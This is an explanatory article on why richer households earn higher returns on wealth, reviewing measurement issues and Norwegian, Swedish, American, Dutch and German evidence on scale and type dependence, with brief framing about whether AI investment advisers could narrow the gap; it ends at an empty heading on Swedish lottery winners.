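# Why wealthier investors earn higher returns, and whether AI advice would erase the gap

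## What counts as a return on wealth

The return on wealth is the income and capital gains that a household's wealth produces in a year, as a share of that wealth. Income includes interest, dividends, rent and business profits, while capital gains are increases in the price of assets such as houses and shares. Administrative records from Norway and Sweden show that richer households tend to earn higher returns than poorer ones. Economists disagree about how large the difference is and how much of it comes from taking more risk, avoiding unnecessary costs, owning private businesses or affording better research. An AI adviser, meaning a chatbot or other system that uses a large language model to recommend investments, could give almost anyone competent advice very cheaply. How much that would narrow the gap depends on its causes, because an adviser can steer a client out of an expensive fund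 but may not be able to get a small saver into a private deal.

Small differences in return matter because they compound. Over 40 years, $100 grows to about $480 at 4% a year and to about $1,029 at 6%. If a household earning 6% also starts with ten times as much money as one earning 4%, it finishes with about 21 times as much.

### What to count, and what to divide by

Gross wealth is the value of everything a household owns. Net worth is gross wealth minus debt, so a family with a $300,000 house and a $200,000 mortgage has $100,000 of net worth in it. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used tax records for the whole Norwegian population. These records are unusually complete because Norway taxes wealth and banks and brokers report holdings directly to the tax authority. Between 2005 and 2015, the average person in their data owned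 about $399,000 of assets, mostly housing, and owed about $123,000, leaving about $275,000 of net worth.

Some of the return on those assets is never paid in cash. For housing, Fagereng and colleagues counted the change in price plus the rent that owners save by living in their own homes, which they set at 2.88% of the house's value. For a private business, they counted dividends plus the owner's share of the profits that the firm kept. They left out pride of ownership and the free services that come with a checking account because neither increases wealth. They also subtracted inflation, so their figures are real returns.

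The wealth in the denominator must be measured just as carefully. Suppose someone opens the year with $1,000, deposits another $100,000 halfway through and earns $2,000. Dividing the earnings by the opening balance gives a misleading return of 200%. Adding half of the year's net deposits to the opening balance gives $51,000, and a more sensible return of 3.9%. The return also depends on how assets are valued. A profit of $10,000 is 10% of a business that the tax office values at $100,000, but only 5% if a buyer would pay $200,000 for it. Since private businesses make up most of the largest fortunes, undervaluing them would make the rich look like better investors than they are.

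Dividing income by net worth gives misleading returns for people who owe more than they own. A person with $10,000 of assets, $15,000 of debt and a $500 loss for the year would show a return of plus 10%, because both the loss and the net worth are negative. Fagereng and colleagues avoided this by dividing by gross wealth, even in the measure they call the return to net worth. Their average real return is 3.8%, but the same income divided by the average Norwegian's net worth would be roughly 5.5%.

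### Risk, and what is left over

The risk-free rate is what an investor can earn with practically no chance of loss, usually on short-term government bills. A risk premium is the average return above that rate that investors earn for bearing a risk. If bills pay 1% and shares return 6% on average, the premium on shares, called the equity premium, is 5 percentage points.

Standard theory predicts that investors earn a premium only for systematic risk, which they can't remove by diversifying. A recession is a systematic risk because it hurts nearly every company at once. A fire at one company's factory is an idiosyncratic risk, and an investor who owns 500 companies will hardly notice it. Beta measures exposure to systematic risk, so a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to move half as much as the market. If bills return 1% and the market premium is 5 points, that portfolio should average 3.5%.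 If it averages 4.5% over many years, the extra point is alpha. Economists read alpha as a sign of skill, access or information, but it can also come from a risk missing from the model.

A simpler check is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. Volatility here means the standard deviation, or the typical size of the swings around the average. A portfolio that averages 7% with 15% volatility, when the risk-free rate is 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. An investor who borrows at 1% to double the position raises the average return to 13% and the volatility to 30%, but the ratio stays at 0.4 because the extra return came from taking more risk.

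These pieces add up to a formula:

Return on assets = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium + alpha − fees and other avoidable costs

The equation holds by construction, because alpha is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. In any single year, alpha therefore includes a lot of luck.

In the textbook model of Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson, everyone can buy the same investments and people differ only in their aversion to risk. Each investor's share of risky assets equals the premium (the extra return expected over safe assets) divided by the product of risk aversion and variance, which is volatility squared. With a 5-point premium, 20% volatility and bills paying 1%, someone with a risk aversion of 3 puts 42% into shares and can expect a return of about 3.1%. Someone with a risk aversion of 6 puts in 21% and can expect about 2%. The second investor ends up poorer but has made no mistake.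 Fagereng and colleagues used this model as a benchmark. If it described Norway, people with the same share of risky financial assets would earn the same return in any given year. Instead, their returns differed, and the differences grew as the risky share rose. Poor diversification can produce such a spread through luck alone, so the spread is not yet evidence of skill.

The realized return is what an investor got. The expected return is the average that an asset-pricing model predicts from a portfolio's risks. The Oslo stock market returned −52% in 2008, although such models estimate a positive expected return on its shares. Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini used expected returns to study Swedish households. Decades of market prices give a steadier average than a few years of one person's results, but this method assigns the same return to everyone who holds a given share, whenever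 they bought and sold. Fagereng and colleagues used realized returns for that reason. Norwegian households bought near the peak and sold near the bottom of 2008 and 2009, so individuals earned an equity premium of about 5.4 points from 2005 to 2015 while the market as a whole delivered 11.2, a shortfall that expected returns would not include.

### From assets to net worth

Debt turns the return on assets into a different return for the owner:

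Return on net worth = return on assets + (debt ÷ net worth) × (return on assets − interest rate on debt)

A household close to the Norwegian average might have $400,000 of assets and $120,000 of debt, so its net worth is $280,000. In this example, the risk-free rate is 1%, the premium is 5 points, and the household has a beta of 0.6, an alpha of zero and avoidable costs of 0.5% a year. The first formula gives a return on assets of 1 + 3 + 0 − 0.5 = 3.5%, or $14,000. At a mortgage rate of 2.5%, the household pays $3,000 in interest and keeps $11,000, a 3.9% return on net worth. Borrowing raised the return because the assets earned more than the mortgage rate.

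If the avoidable costs rise to 2%, the assets earn 2%, less than the mortgage rate, and the return on net worth falls to 1.8%. The extra 1.5 points of cost lower the return on net worth by 2.1 points because the household pays fees on everything it holds, including the part bought with borrowed money. The interest rate matters at least as much. In the Norwegian data, long-term debt, mostly mortgages, carried an average real rate of 2.3%, and consumer debt carried 9.6%. With costs back at 0.5% but the whole $120,000 owed at 9.6%, the household would earn 0.9% on its net worth.

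### Why volatility slows growth

A portfolio that gains 30% one year and loses 20% the next has an average return of 5%, but it grows by only about 2% a year, because $100 becomes $130 and then $104. The growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance. Here the volatility is 25%, so the variance is 6.25%, and subtracting half of that from 5% gives about 1.9%.

The effect is modest for a diversified portfolio but severe for a concentrated one. A diversified portfolio with an average return of 6% and 15% volatility grows about 4.9% a year, which typically turns $100 into around $670 over 40 years. A concentrated portfolio with the same average return but 30% volatility grows about 1.5% a year, which typically turns $100 into around $180. A few holders of the concentrated portfolio will do so well that the average across all holders stays about the same, but most will end up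 far behind.

Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish (2019), in *Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?*, studied individual investors in India and found that larger accounts had no higher simple average returns than smaller ones. Larger accounts did have higher log returns, which track compound growth, because they were better diversified. The rich can therefore pull ahead without picking better shares, and comparing only simple averages would not show their advantage.

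### Returns in theories of inequality

Returns can rise with wealth in two ways. Under scale dependence, having more wealth itself raises returns, for example because a richer investor can more easily afford research. Spending $50,000 on research would take 0.05% of a $100 million portfolio but half of a $100,000 one. Under type dependence, some people persistently earn more at any level of wealth, through skill, knowledge or a taste for risk, and many of them become rich as a result. Kenneth Arrow's *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income* (technical report 1986, journal article 1987) gave an early argument for scale dependence, that information is worth more to people with more to invest.

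The idea reached a wide audience through Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). Lacking good data on the returns of rich individuals, Piketty turned to American university endowments, which publish their results. These are the average real returns from 1980 to 2010, after management costs:

| Endowment | Number of universities | Real return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 3 | 10.2% |
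| Over $1 billion (including those three) | 60 | 8.8% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 66 | 7.8% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 226 | 7.1% |
| Under $100 million | 498 | 6.2% |

Over 30 years, $100 becomes about $1,840 at the top rate and about $610 at the bottom one. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* restates Piketty's explanation that larger funds can hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments. In his *Book Review* of Piketty, Scott Alexander asks why, if scale is all that matters, some mutual fund doesn't pool retirees' savings and invest like Harvard. A shortage of good deals might explain this, but then the largest funds should run out of them first.

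Later work on endowments supports the link between size and return more strongly than it supports the explanation for it. Lerner, Schoar and Wang, in *Secrets of the Academy*, examined 1,300 endowments between 1992 and 2005 and linked high returns to alternative assets (holdings outside listed shares, bonds and cash, such as private equity and hedge funds) and to the quality of the student body. They credited the elite endowments' returns to both economies of scale and skill, so the case combines scale and type dependence. *Do The Rich Know Better?* reproduced Piketty's link between size and return, but when it replaced raw returns with Sharpe ratios, the link became negligible or even negative. This suggests that the big endowments earned more mostly because they took more risk. In a later decade, the average endowment earned 4.6% a year before inflation, less than the 5.3% from a plain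 index mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, as the economist Dean Baker pointed out. Endowments also have professional staff and no children to support, so they are a weak guide to what families earn.

Economists who model inequality study returns because differences in pay do not produce fortunes as large as the real ones. Fagereng and colleagues cite one model that comes close to matching American wealth, but only by assuming that the top 0.25% of earners make 400 to 600 times the median income, when the true figure is at most 34 times. Models in which some families persistently earn higher returns, and partly pass them on to their children, match the top of the wealth distribution much better.

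*The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) shows that standard models, in which everyone's income grows by random percentages from the same distribution, cannot account for how fast top incomes rose in the United States. *Supplement to "The Dynamics of Inequality"* extends the argument to wealth. In its model, the logarithm of a large fortune grows, relative to the economy, at the after-tax return minus economic growth, minus the share of wealth that the owner spends, minus half the variance, which is the volatility penalty. *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics* (Piketty, 2015) stresses that a wider gap between the after-tax return and economic growth amplifies whatever inequality chance creates. With volatility of 30%, a lasting increase of 0.6 percentage points in that gap eventually raises the top 0.1%'s share of the top 1%'s wealth from about 40%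 to about 45%.

Gabaix and colleagues calculated that the model's wealth distribution would need at least 26 years to cover half the distance to its new shape. That is too slow to match even the gradual rise in top wealth shares in American survey data, and estimates from tax data show a much steeper rise. Gabaix and colleagues wrote that scale dependence and type dependence, in returns or in saving, both have the potential to produce fast changes in wealth inequality. Fagereng and colleagues argued that for returns to have this effect in practice, they must differ between individuals, persist over time, rise with wealth and carry over to some extent from parents to children.

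## How much more wealthy households earn

Returns rise with wealth in most of the countries where economists have measured them, but the published gaps range from less than half a percentage point to 18 points. Much of that range comes from differences in measurement. Some studies divide a household's income by everything it owns, others by its net worth. Some count homes, private businesses and pensions, while others count only savings accounts, shares and bonds. The gap also depends on whether the comparison starts with people who are deep in debt or with people who already have a wealth manager.

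### Norway and the effect of debt

Fagereng and colleagues ranked Norwegian residents aged 20 to 75 by net worth and averaged the returns at each percentile. People at the 90th percentile, who were richer than nine in ten of them, earned 18 percentage points a year more than people at the 10th. After tax, the difference was 10 points.

Norwegians at the 99th percentile of wealth earned about 1.9 points more than those at the median, far less than the 18-point gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. *Wealth Inequality in the US* (Xavier, 2020) gives average Norwegian returns of −1.5% at the 20th percentile, 3.8% at the 50th and roughly 5.7% at the 99th. If the return at the 90th percentile lies between the last two figures, the return at the 10th must be between about −12% and −14%. That means 11 to 13 of the 18 points arise between the 10th and 20th percentiles, among people who owe more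 than they own.

The people at the bottom have such poor returns mainly because the measure subtracts the interest on all their debt but divides by assets alone:

Norwegian measure = return on assets − (debt ÷ assets) × interest rate on debt

Debt averages about 12 times assets in the bottom tenth and 7 times in the next tenth. Someone with $10,000 in the bank and $70,000 of loans at a real rate of 2% pays $1,400 a year in real interest. If the bank account earns nothing after inflation, the measured return is −14%. A recent graduate with student loans could be in this position without having made a bad investment. The data also leave out cars, boats and cabins, so if a person borrowed to buy a car, the data include the loan but not the car.

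Some of the others at the bottom are business owners. Entrepreneurs are as common among the poorest 1% of Norwegians by net worth as among the richest 10%. The entrepreneurs in the poorest 1% are mostly young, and they either borrowed heavily to start a company or own one that has lost nearly all its value.

Debt at a positive interest rate always lowers the return measured against total assets, but it can greatly raise the return measured against net worth. Suppose a first-time buyer has a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage. The house returns 5%, or $10,000, and the mortgage costs 2.5%, or $4,500. The remaining $5,500 is 2.75% of the buyer's assets but 27.5% of the buyer's net worth.

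Measuring returns on net worth instead of assets also narrows the Norwegian gap higher up the wealth distribution. People between the median and the 90th percentile owe about 22% of their assets on average, so a return of 3.8% on assets becomes about 4.9% on net worth. Near the 99th percentile, debt is only 7% to 10% of assets, so a 5.7% return becomes about 6.2%. The gap falls from 1.9 points to roughly 1.3. This is a rough calculation because it applies the average debt of a whole bracket to a single percentile.

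Taxes cut the gap from 18 points to 10 largely because Norwegians can deduct interest from their taxable income. For much of the period the tax rate on capital income was 28%. Someone with $10,000 of assets who pays $2,800 in interest saves $784 in tax, which adds almost 8 points to the measured return. Richer people have less debt, so they deduct less interest, and they pay more of the wealth tax, which was around 1% a year on wealth above an exemption. The tax office valued homes at a fraction of their market value, so the wealth tax fell more heavily on other assets.

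Fagereng and colleagues find a much smaller gap in returns on financial wealth, which excludes homes, private businesses and debt. The average real return rises from −0.44% at the 10th percentile of financial wealth to 1.15% at the 90th, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Bank deposits make up 95% of the financial wealth of the bottom tenth and 25% of that of the top 0.01%. In some years, such as 2008 and 2011, the stock market fell so far that wealthier households earned lower returns over at least part of the range.

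None of these comparisons covers the very wealthiest households, whose wealth is mainly in private businesses. In Norway, returns rise faster and faster with wealth above roughly the 80th percentile of net worth, mainly because of those businesses. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer and colleagues, 2026) used Norwegian records from 1993 to 2019 to follow households for up to 26 years, and measured their after-tax returns as a share of net worth. Among households aged 50 to 54, the top 0.1% earned an average of 9.1% a year, while those below the median earned 1.4%, leaving out households with negative or almost no net worth.

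That comparison ranks households by the wealth they ended up with, so it favors people whose investments happened to do well. But Hubmer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked households by their starting wealth. The gap was smaller among older people, at 3.5 points for households aged 80 and above. Higher returns accounted for about a quarter of the difference in wealth between the top 0.1% and the middle at ages 50 to 54. Higher saving rates accounted for 39% and inheritances for 33%, so equal returns would have left most of the difference.

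### Sweden and the flat middle

*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) uses records of every Swedish household's full balance sheet from 2000 to 2007. The records list each bank account, security, property and private company separately. The paper adds an estimate of pension savings, which the Norwegian studies leave out.

The researchers estimated expected returns by measuring how strongly each asset moves with broad markets, such as Swedish shares, global shares and house prices, then multiplying those sensitivities by what each market earned over several decades. Swedish shares, for example, beat short-term government bills by an average of 8.7 percentage points a year from 1983 to 2016. A household with half its money in a Swedish index fund and half in the bank would have an expected return about 4.35 percentage points above the risk-free rate, regardless of how the fund performed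 in 2003.

On gross wealth, the expected return above the risk-free rate rises all the way up the distribution:

| Position by net worth | Expected return on gross wealth, above the risk-free rate |
|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 2.2% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 4.9% |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 6.2% |
| Top 0.01% (476 households) | 7.9% |

The expected return on net worth follows a different pattern. It is 0.4% in the second-lowest tenth, where borrowing is expensive and mostly does not pay for assets with high returns. It climbs to between 4.5% and 5% by the 30th percentile and stays there until the 90th, then rises again to 8.3% for the top 0.01%.

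The middle is flat because two effects roughly cancel. As households get richer, they hold assets with higher expected returns, but they also have smaller mortgages relative to what they own, so borrowing raises their returns less. Suppose one household's assets earn 3.8% above the risk-free rate and its debts, which cost 2.4% above that rate, equal 40% of its assets. Its return on net worth is 3.8 + 0.67 × (3.8 − 2.4), or about 4.7%. A richer household earns 4.5% on its assets and pays the same rate on its debts, but they equal only 15% of its assets, so it earns about 4.9% on its net worth. Its assets earn 0.7 points more than the first household's, but its return on net worth is less than 0.2 points higher.

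The poorer household earns its return by taking more risk with its own money, since a fall in house prices would cost it a larger share of its net worth. The wealthiest households have little debt, so their returns on gross wealth and net worth are nearly the same. Bach and colleagues attribute most of the rise in returns with wealth to systematic risk, while Fagereng and colleagues give skill a larger role.

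### The United States

American tax records do not list what people own, so Xavier used the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve runs every three years. Her estimates cover 1990 to 2019 and measure returns as a share of net worth. The average return was 3.6% for households between the 20th and 40th percentiles and 8.3% for the richest 1%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points before rounding.

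As in Sweden, returns varied little in the middle of the wealth distribution, with every group between the 20th and 90th percentiles earning between 3.3% and 3.9%. The return rose to 5.1% between the 90th and 95th percentiles, 6.3% between the 95th and 97th, and 7.5% between the 97th and 99th. The return on all American household wealth was 6.8%, and only the richest 3% earned more. The average is that high because those households own so much of the wealth.

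Xavier calculated each return from an asset's income, such as interest, dividends or business profits, and its change in price. The survey reports the income but not enough about price changes, so she took those from national figures and applied the same percentage gain to everyone who owned that type of asset. A homeowner in Detroit and one in San Francisco therefore get the same percentage gain, although house prices in the two cities moved very differently.

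In her estimates, both the mix of assets and the return on each type contribute to the gap. If every group held the same mix but kept its own returns, the gap between the 20th–40th percentile group and the top 1% would fall from 4.7 points to 2.2. If every group instead earned the same return on each type of asset but kept its own mix, that gap would fall to 0.7 points. Households in the middle would still earn 2.3 points less than the top 1%, because they own fewer businesses and shares. Most of the effect of equalizing returns comes from housing, where the measured return rises from 3% at the bottom to 6.2% at the top.

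The estimated return of the richest 1% depends heavily on private businesses, which make up about 38% of the group's assets. Xavier finds that these businesses returned 13.4% a year, twice the 6.7% on listed shares. *Rates of return on private and public businesses* (2025), a Federal Reserve paper that uses the same survey, finds instead that public companies have generally earned more than private ones over the past 30 years, except in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. If private businesses had earned only 6.7%, the return of the top 1% would be about 2.5 points lower, or roughly 5.7%. The rich would still be ahead of the middle, but by about 2 points instead of more than 4.

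Balloch and Richers (2023) note in *Asset Allocation and Returns in the Portfolios of the Wealthy* that the survey also covers only around 700 households in the top 1% and leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list. They instead used records that wealth managers keep for about 180,000 investors. These records show the monthly value and performance of each investment from 2016 to 2022, including gains the investor has not yet cashed in. Roughly 40,000 of the investors have more than $3 million, about what it takes to enter the top 1%.

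The gap almost disappears in these records. Investors with less than $3 million earned 3.88% a year on average, and those with more than $100 million earned 4.33%. Over 40 years, $100 grows to about $458 at the lower rate and $545 at the higher one. At Xavier's returns, it grows to about $413 for the 20th–40th percentile group and $2,380 for the top 1%.

Returns varied far more within each group than between groups. The standard deviation across investors was 5.1 percentage points for portfolios below $3 million and 5.9 points for those above $100 million, so many investors with small portfolios did better than many of the very rich. The gap between groups was wider at the 90th percentile of returns, where the smallest portfolios earned 9.3% and the largest 10.5%.

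The average gap is small partly because everyone in the data has a wealth manager and the median investor has $600,000. The comparison therefore leaves out poorer households and people who invest without help. The records also contain little about debt, and they include homes and private businesses only when a client has disclosed them.

The size of the gap may also depend on the years studied. Listed shares returned 11.1% a year over the period, and investors with less than $3 million kept about half their money in them. Those with more than $100 million kept less than a third in listed shares and more in private equity and other alternatives. The gap could have been larger in a period of weaker stock markets.

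### Countries where the result depends on the data

*Return Heterogeneity vs. Participation* (Longmuir, 2026) found no systematic link between returns and financial wealth in the Netherlands. Longmuir used a household survey run by the Dutch central bank and estimated returns with the capital asset pricing model, which predicts an asset's return from how strongly it moves with the market. In his simulations, wealth inequality stayed stable under current Dutch conditions but grew if returns rose or became more unequal, especially if many people stayed out of the stock market.

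This is an exception to the general pattern, though a narrower one than it may seem. Financial wealth excludes homes and private businesses, and even in Norway the gap for financial wealth was only 1.6 points. A survey with far fewer people could easily miss that gap. A model based on beta also leaves out any extra return that rich investors get from lower fees or better choices.

In *Robust Estimation of Private Business Wealth*, by contrast, Toussaint (2024) found that larger private businesses earned higher returns once he corrected their estimated values. He used Dutch administrative data to link all incorporated firms to their owners for 2008 to 2020. With the original values, returns were flat or rose only slightly with firm size. With the corrected values, they rose strongly, and most steeply among the largest tenth of firms. The same was true when he grouped the firms by owner.

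The correction matters because an error in a firm's value affects both its measured size and its measured return. Two firms that are each worth €1 million and each earn €80,000 have a return of 8%. If one is recorded at €800,000 and the other at €1.2 million, their returns appear to be 10% and 6.7%, so the firm that looks larger also looks less profitable. Random errors like these can hide a real advantage for large firms. Undervaluing every private firm, by contrast, exaggerates the advantage of rich households.

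Toussaint estimated each firm's value from three years of profits. He then kept only the part of that estimate that the firm's capital, such as its buildings, machines and patents, could explain. His method assumes that value and capital move together in a stable way, so the direction of the slope is more certain than its exact size.

In *Differential Returns in Germany*, Lagemann and Rehm (2025) estimated returns by combining a 2019 survey of 20,819 people with average market returns from 1995 to 2020. Before inflation, assets returned 1% a year for the poorer half, 5.4% for the next 40% and 6.3% for the richest tenth. The middle group earned more than the poorer half mainly because far more of its members own housing. After inflation and interest payments, the poorer half earned −0.3% a year.

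Lagemann and Rehm assumed that everyone earns the same return on a given type of asset, so the gap they found comes entirely from differences in what people own. It would not reflect better stock picking or lower fees among the rich. They also cite tax records from the Swiss canton of Bern, where the top 1% earned twice the return of the median household on financial assets.

### Which gaps can be compared

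| Country and study | Data | Return and wealth concept | Groups compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Fagereng and colleagues | Tax records, 2005–2015 | Realized return after interest, divided by gross wealth | 10th and 90th percentiles of net worth | 18 before tax, 10 after |
| Norway, Fagereng and colleagues | Same | Realized return on financial wealth | 10th and 90th percentiles of financial wealth | 1.6 |
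| Norway, Hubmer and colleagues | Tax records, 1993–2019 | Realized return on net worth, after tax | Lower half and top 0.1%, ages 50–54 | 7.7 |
| Sweden, Bach and colleagues | Administrative records, 2000–2007 | Expected return on gross wealth | Bottom 10% and top 0.01% | 5.7 |
| Sweden, Bach and colleagues | Same | Expected return on net worth | Second-lowest tenth and top 0.01% | 7.9 |
| United States, Xavier | Survey, 1989–2019 | Estimated return on net worth | 20th–40th percentiles and top 1% | 4.6 |
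| United States, Balloch and Richers | Wealth managers' records, 2016–2022 | Realized return on managed portfolios | Below $3 million and above $100 million | 0.45 |
| Netherlands, Longmuir | Survey | Model-based return on financial wealth | All levels of financial wealth | No systematic gap |
| Germany, Lagemann and Rehm | Survey, 2019, with market returns for 1995–2020 | Average market return on gross wealth | Poorer half and richest tenth | 5.3 |

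The gaps between groups are easier to compare across countries than the returns. Fagereng and colleagues subtract inflation from returns, Lagemann and Rehm's main figures do not, and Bach and colleagues subtract the risk-free rate. Taking the difference between two groups in the same country removes most of the effect of these choices. The gap still depends on the denominator and the groups chosen, so the other countries have no figure comparable to Norway's 18-point gap.

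A fairer comparison starts at the median, where few people have more debt than assets. In Norway, the return rises by about 1.9 percentage points from the median to the 99th percentile. By Xavier's reading of the Swedish results, the expected return on net worth is 4.7% just above the median and at least 6.6% within the top 1%, a difference of at least about 1.9 points. Her own American estimates rise by around 4 points over the same range, or about 2 if private businesses earned no more than listed shares. The Norwegian and Swedish figures match partly by luck, since the Norwegian one is a return on gross wealth and the Swedish one is a return on net worth.

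Pensions make up 49% of the gross wealth of Swedish households between the 40th and 50th percentiles, but only 0.4% for the top 0.01%. Part of that pension money is in shares, so including it raises the measured returns of the middle and narrows the gap with the top. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Pension wealth returns in Danish households* reports that most Danish households earn a positive return on net financial wealth when pensions are included.

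The Norwegian and Dutch studies of financial wealth are reasonably comparable, and both suggest that the gap is small when homes, businesses and debts are excluded. Balloch and Richers's result is harder to compare with the others. The closest Swedish comparison, between households at the 90th to 95th percentiles and the top 0.01%, shows a gap of 3 percentage points in returns on gross wealth. But private businesses make up 62% of that top group's assets, and Balloch and Richers's American records cover such businesses only partly.

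## Whether wealth raises returns or good investors become wealthy

Rich households may earn higher returns because a large fortune itself raises returns (scale dependence) or because people who invest well tend to become rich (type dependence). An AI adviser could probably do more about type than about scale, because it can give people knowledge but not a fortune. But type also includes a talent for running a company and a tolerance for risk, which advice may not change, and one advantage of scale, being able to pay for research, could shrink if research becomes cheap for everyone.

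Economists can't distinguish type dependence from scale dependence by looking at the distribution of wealth. Gaillard and Wangner (2021), in *Wealth, Returns, and Taxation*, built a model of the American economy and found that either one alone produced nearly the same distributions of wealth and returns. Yet the best policies were opposite. With type dependence alone, the best policy was a 2.4% tax on wealth above $550,000, because the tax reduced the fortunes of people with low returns and left more capital with skilled investors. With scale dependence alone, it was a 0.8% subsidy, because people who lost wealth also took fewer risks and earned less on what remained. To tell the two apart, economists have to follow the same people over time, compare relatives, or find people who became richer by chance.

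### Persistent returns in Norway

Fagereng and colleagues predicted each Norwegian's yearly return from observable traits, such as age, education, wealth and the mix of assets and debts. These traits explained about a third of the variation in returns. They then added an individual fixed effect, a constant for each person that measures how far their returns are above or below the prediction on average. If the prediction is 4% every year and someone earns 5%, 7% and 6%, their fixed effect is about 2 percentage points. With fixed effects, the model explained half of the variation.

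A fixed effect shows that a difference in returns persists, but not what causes it. It can reflect skill, a taste for risk that the portfolio data miss, better access to investments, or help from wealthy parents. With only 11 years of returns, it also includes some luck, and correcting for this lowered the standard deviation of the fixed effects from 6.0 to 5.2 points. Even before that correction, persistent differences accounted for only about a quarter of the variance that the observable traits didn't explain, and the rest varied from year to year.

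Fixed effects mattered far more for some parts of a household's finances than for others:

| Return or cost | Variation explained by observable traits | With fixed effects added |
|---|---|---|
| Return on financial wealth | 74% | 76% |
| Return on private businesses | 1% | 8% |
| Interest rate on debt | 19% | 52% |

Once the mix of assets is known, knowing who the investor is does almost nothing to explain returns on financial wealth, so a persistent talent for picking shares can explain little of the difference. Some people do, however, consistently borrow at lower interest rates than others. Norwegians with a university degree in economics or business paid about half a percentage point less than high school graduates, though lenders may also charge less to borrowers they consider safe. Most of the variation in returns on private businesses remains unpredictable, but the persistent differences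 are still very large, with a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points.

Both kinds of dependence appear even in insured bank deposits. These offer a cleaner test because the Norwegian government insured them up to about $260,000, so higher interest was not a reward for risk. Fagereng and colleagues compared accounts below that limit, controlling for the size of the balance and the bank that held it. Adding individual fixed effects still raised the share of variation explained from 52% to 60%. People with persistently high returns tended to use banks that paid more, as did people with more schooling. Doubling the balance was also associated with about a quarter of a percentage point more interest.

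The same researchers also measured how each person's return changed as they moved up or down the wealth ranking. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised the return by 11 points, compared with the 18-point gap between different people at those two positions. Taken at face value, this means scale dependence accounts for about 60% of the gap. But most of that gap arises among people who owe more than they own. Someone who pays off a student loan rises in the ranking and has a higher measured return without investing any differently. The estimate also assumes that each step up the ranking adds the same amount, so it provides little information about the very top.

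### Twins, parents and children

Bach and colleagues compared Swedish twins who lived in separate households. Twins share a family background and many of the traits that might make someone a good investor. If wealth were only a sign of those shared traits, the richer twin should not have a higher expected return. The test is useful because twins often differ enough in wealth. When one twin is in the wealthiest 0.5%, the other is outside it 84% of the time.

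The table shows how much more each group could expect to earn on net worth than households between the 40th and 50th percentiles, in percentage points a year:

| Position by net worth | Whole population | All twins | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 2.09 | 1.73 | 1.45 |
| 99.5th to 99.9th percentile | 2.80 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
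| Top 0.01% | 3.78 | 3.30 | 3.62 |

The link between wealth and expected returns is about as strong within twin pairs as among twins in general, which supports scale dependence, the idea that wealth itself raises returns. There is also support for type dependence, the idea that good investors become wealthy, because knowing which twin pair a household belongs to raises the explained share of variation in expected returns from 7% to 23%.

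The figure for the top 0.01% is less reliable than those for the lower brackets of the top 1%. If twins are as common among the 476 households in the top 0.01% as elsewhere, that group includes only about seven or eight twins in a given year.

The comparison also assumes that richer and poorer twins don't differ in any other way that affects returns. Bach and colleagues ran several tests that supported this assumption, but it is hard to meet. For example, a twin with a talent for business could start a successful company while the other takes a salaried job, and would then have both more wealth and riskier assets. Because the comparison uses expected returns, it can show a shared style of investing but not a shared talent for finding underpriced shares.

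Children whose fathers earn high returns also tend to earn slightly higher returns. Fagereng and colleagues ranked fathers and children by their returns on net worth, each against people born in the same year. Children whose fathers were at the 90th percentile ranked, on average, about 13 percentiles higher than children whose fathers were at the 10th. Accounting for both generations' wealth and education barely changed this link. The link was weaker for returns on financial wealth, and the same adjustment cut it by about a third. Children of fathers with exceptionally high returns mostly earned returns closer to the average. Some of the resemblance may come from sharing a family firm or owning homes in the same area, so inherited ability may explain only part of it.

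### Earnings and returns in the United States

If general ability raises returns, people who do well at work should also do well as investors. Daminato and Pistaferri (2023), in *Heterogeneity in returns to wealth and consumption inequality*, tested this with survey data collected from the same American households every two years from 1998 to 2018. They used household fixed effects to estimate the persistent part of each household's earnings and of its return on wealth. The rank correlation between the two was 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Households at the 10th percentile of persistent earnings averaged the 40th percentile of persistent returns, while those at the 90th averaged the 70th.

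Differences in age, attitudes to risk and money received from relatives explained little of this. Accounting for them lowered the correlation only from 0.54 to 0.44 in the 355 households with all the necessary data. The researchers attribute most of the remainder to cognitive skill. But they inferred that skill from the remainder itself, without using test scores, so it could include anything else that helps people both at work and as investors. In the survey, the top percentile's return on net worth is also about 30 percentage points above the median household's, a much larger gap than in other American estimates, so the rankings are probably more reliable than the returns.

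### How the wealthiest Norwegians became wealthy

*Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* tracks the wealth of Norwegian households over their lives. Those in the top 0.1% at ages 50 to 54 owned 124 times the national average, or about $54 million. In their mid-to-late twenties, they already owned about seven times the average. Over the next 26 years, they kept roughly 90% of their wealth in shares and companies, almost all of it in private businesses. From early on, they had also put more into such assets than other people of the same age and similar wealth, so their later fortunes can't fully explain why they invested this way.

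Within this group, Hubmer and colleagues compared the quarter with the most early wealth and inheritances ("Old Money") with the quarter that had the least ("New Money"). New Money households started with debts slightly larger than their assets and inherited almost nothing, but they earned 12.2% a year on their net worth, compared with 7.5% for Old Money. Most of the difference came from returns on shares and companies, which were 18% for New Money and 8.5% for Old Money. If having more wealth were the main source of high returns, Old Money should have earned more.

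This favors type dependence, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the New Money group leaves out everyone who started a similar company and failed. New Money returns were also more volatile than Old Money returns.

A comparison across the whole population supports the same conclusion. Returns on shares and companies rose from 12% for households below median wealth to more than 16% within the richest tenth, then fell to 11% for the top 0.1%. The very richest still earned more on their total wealth because they held more of it in these assets.

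### Swedish lottery winners

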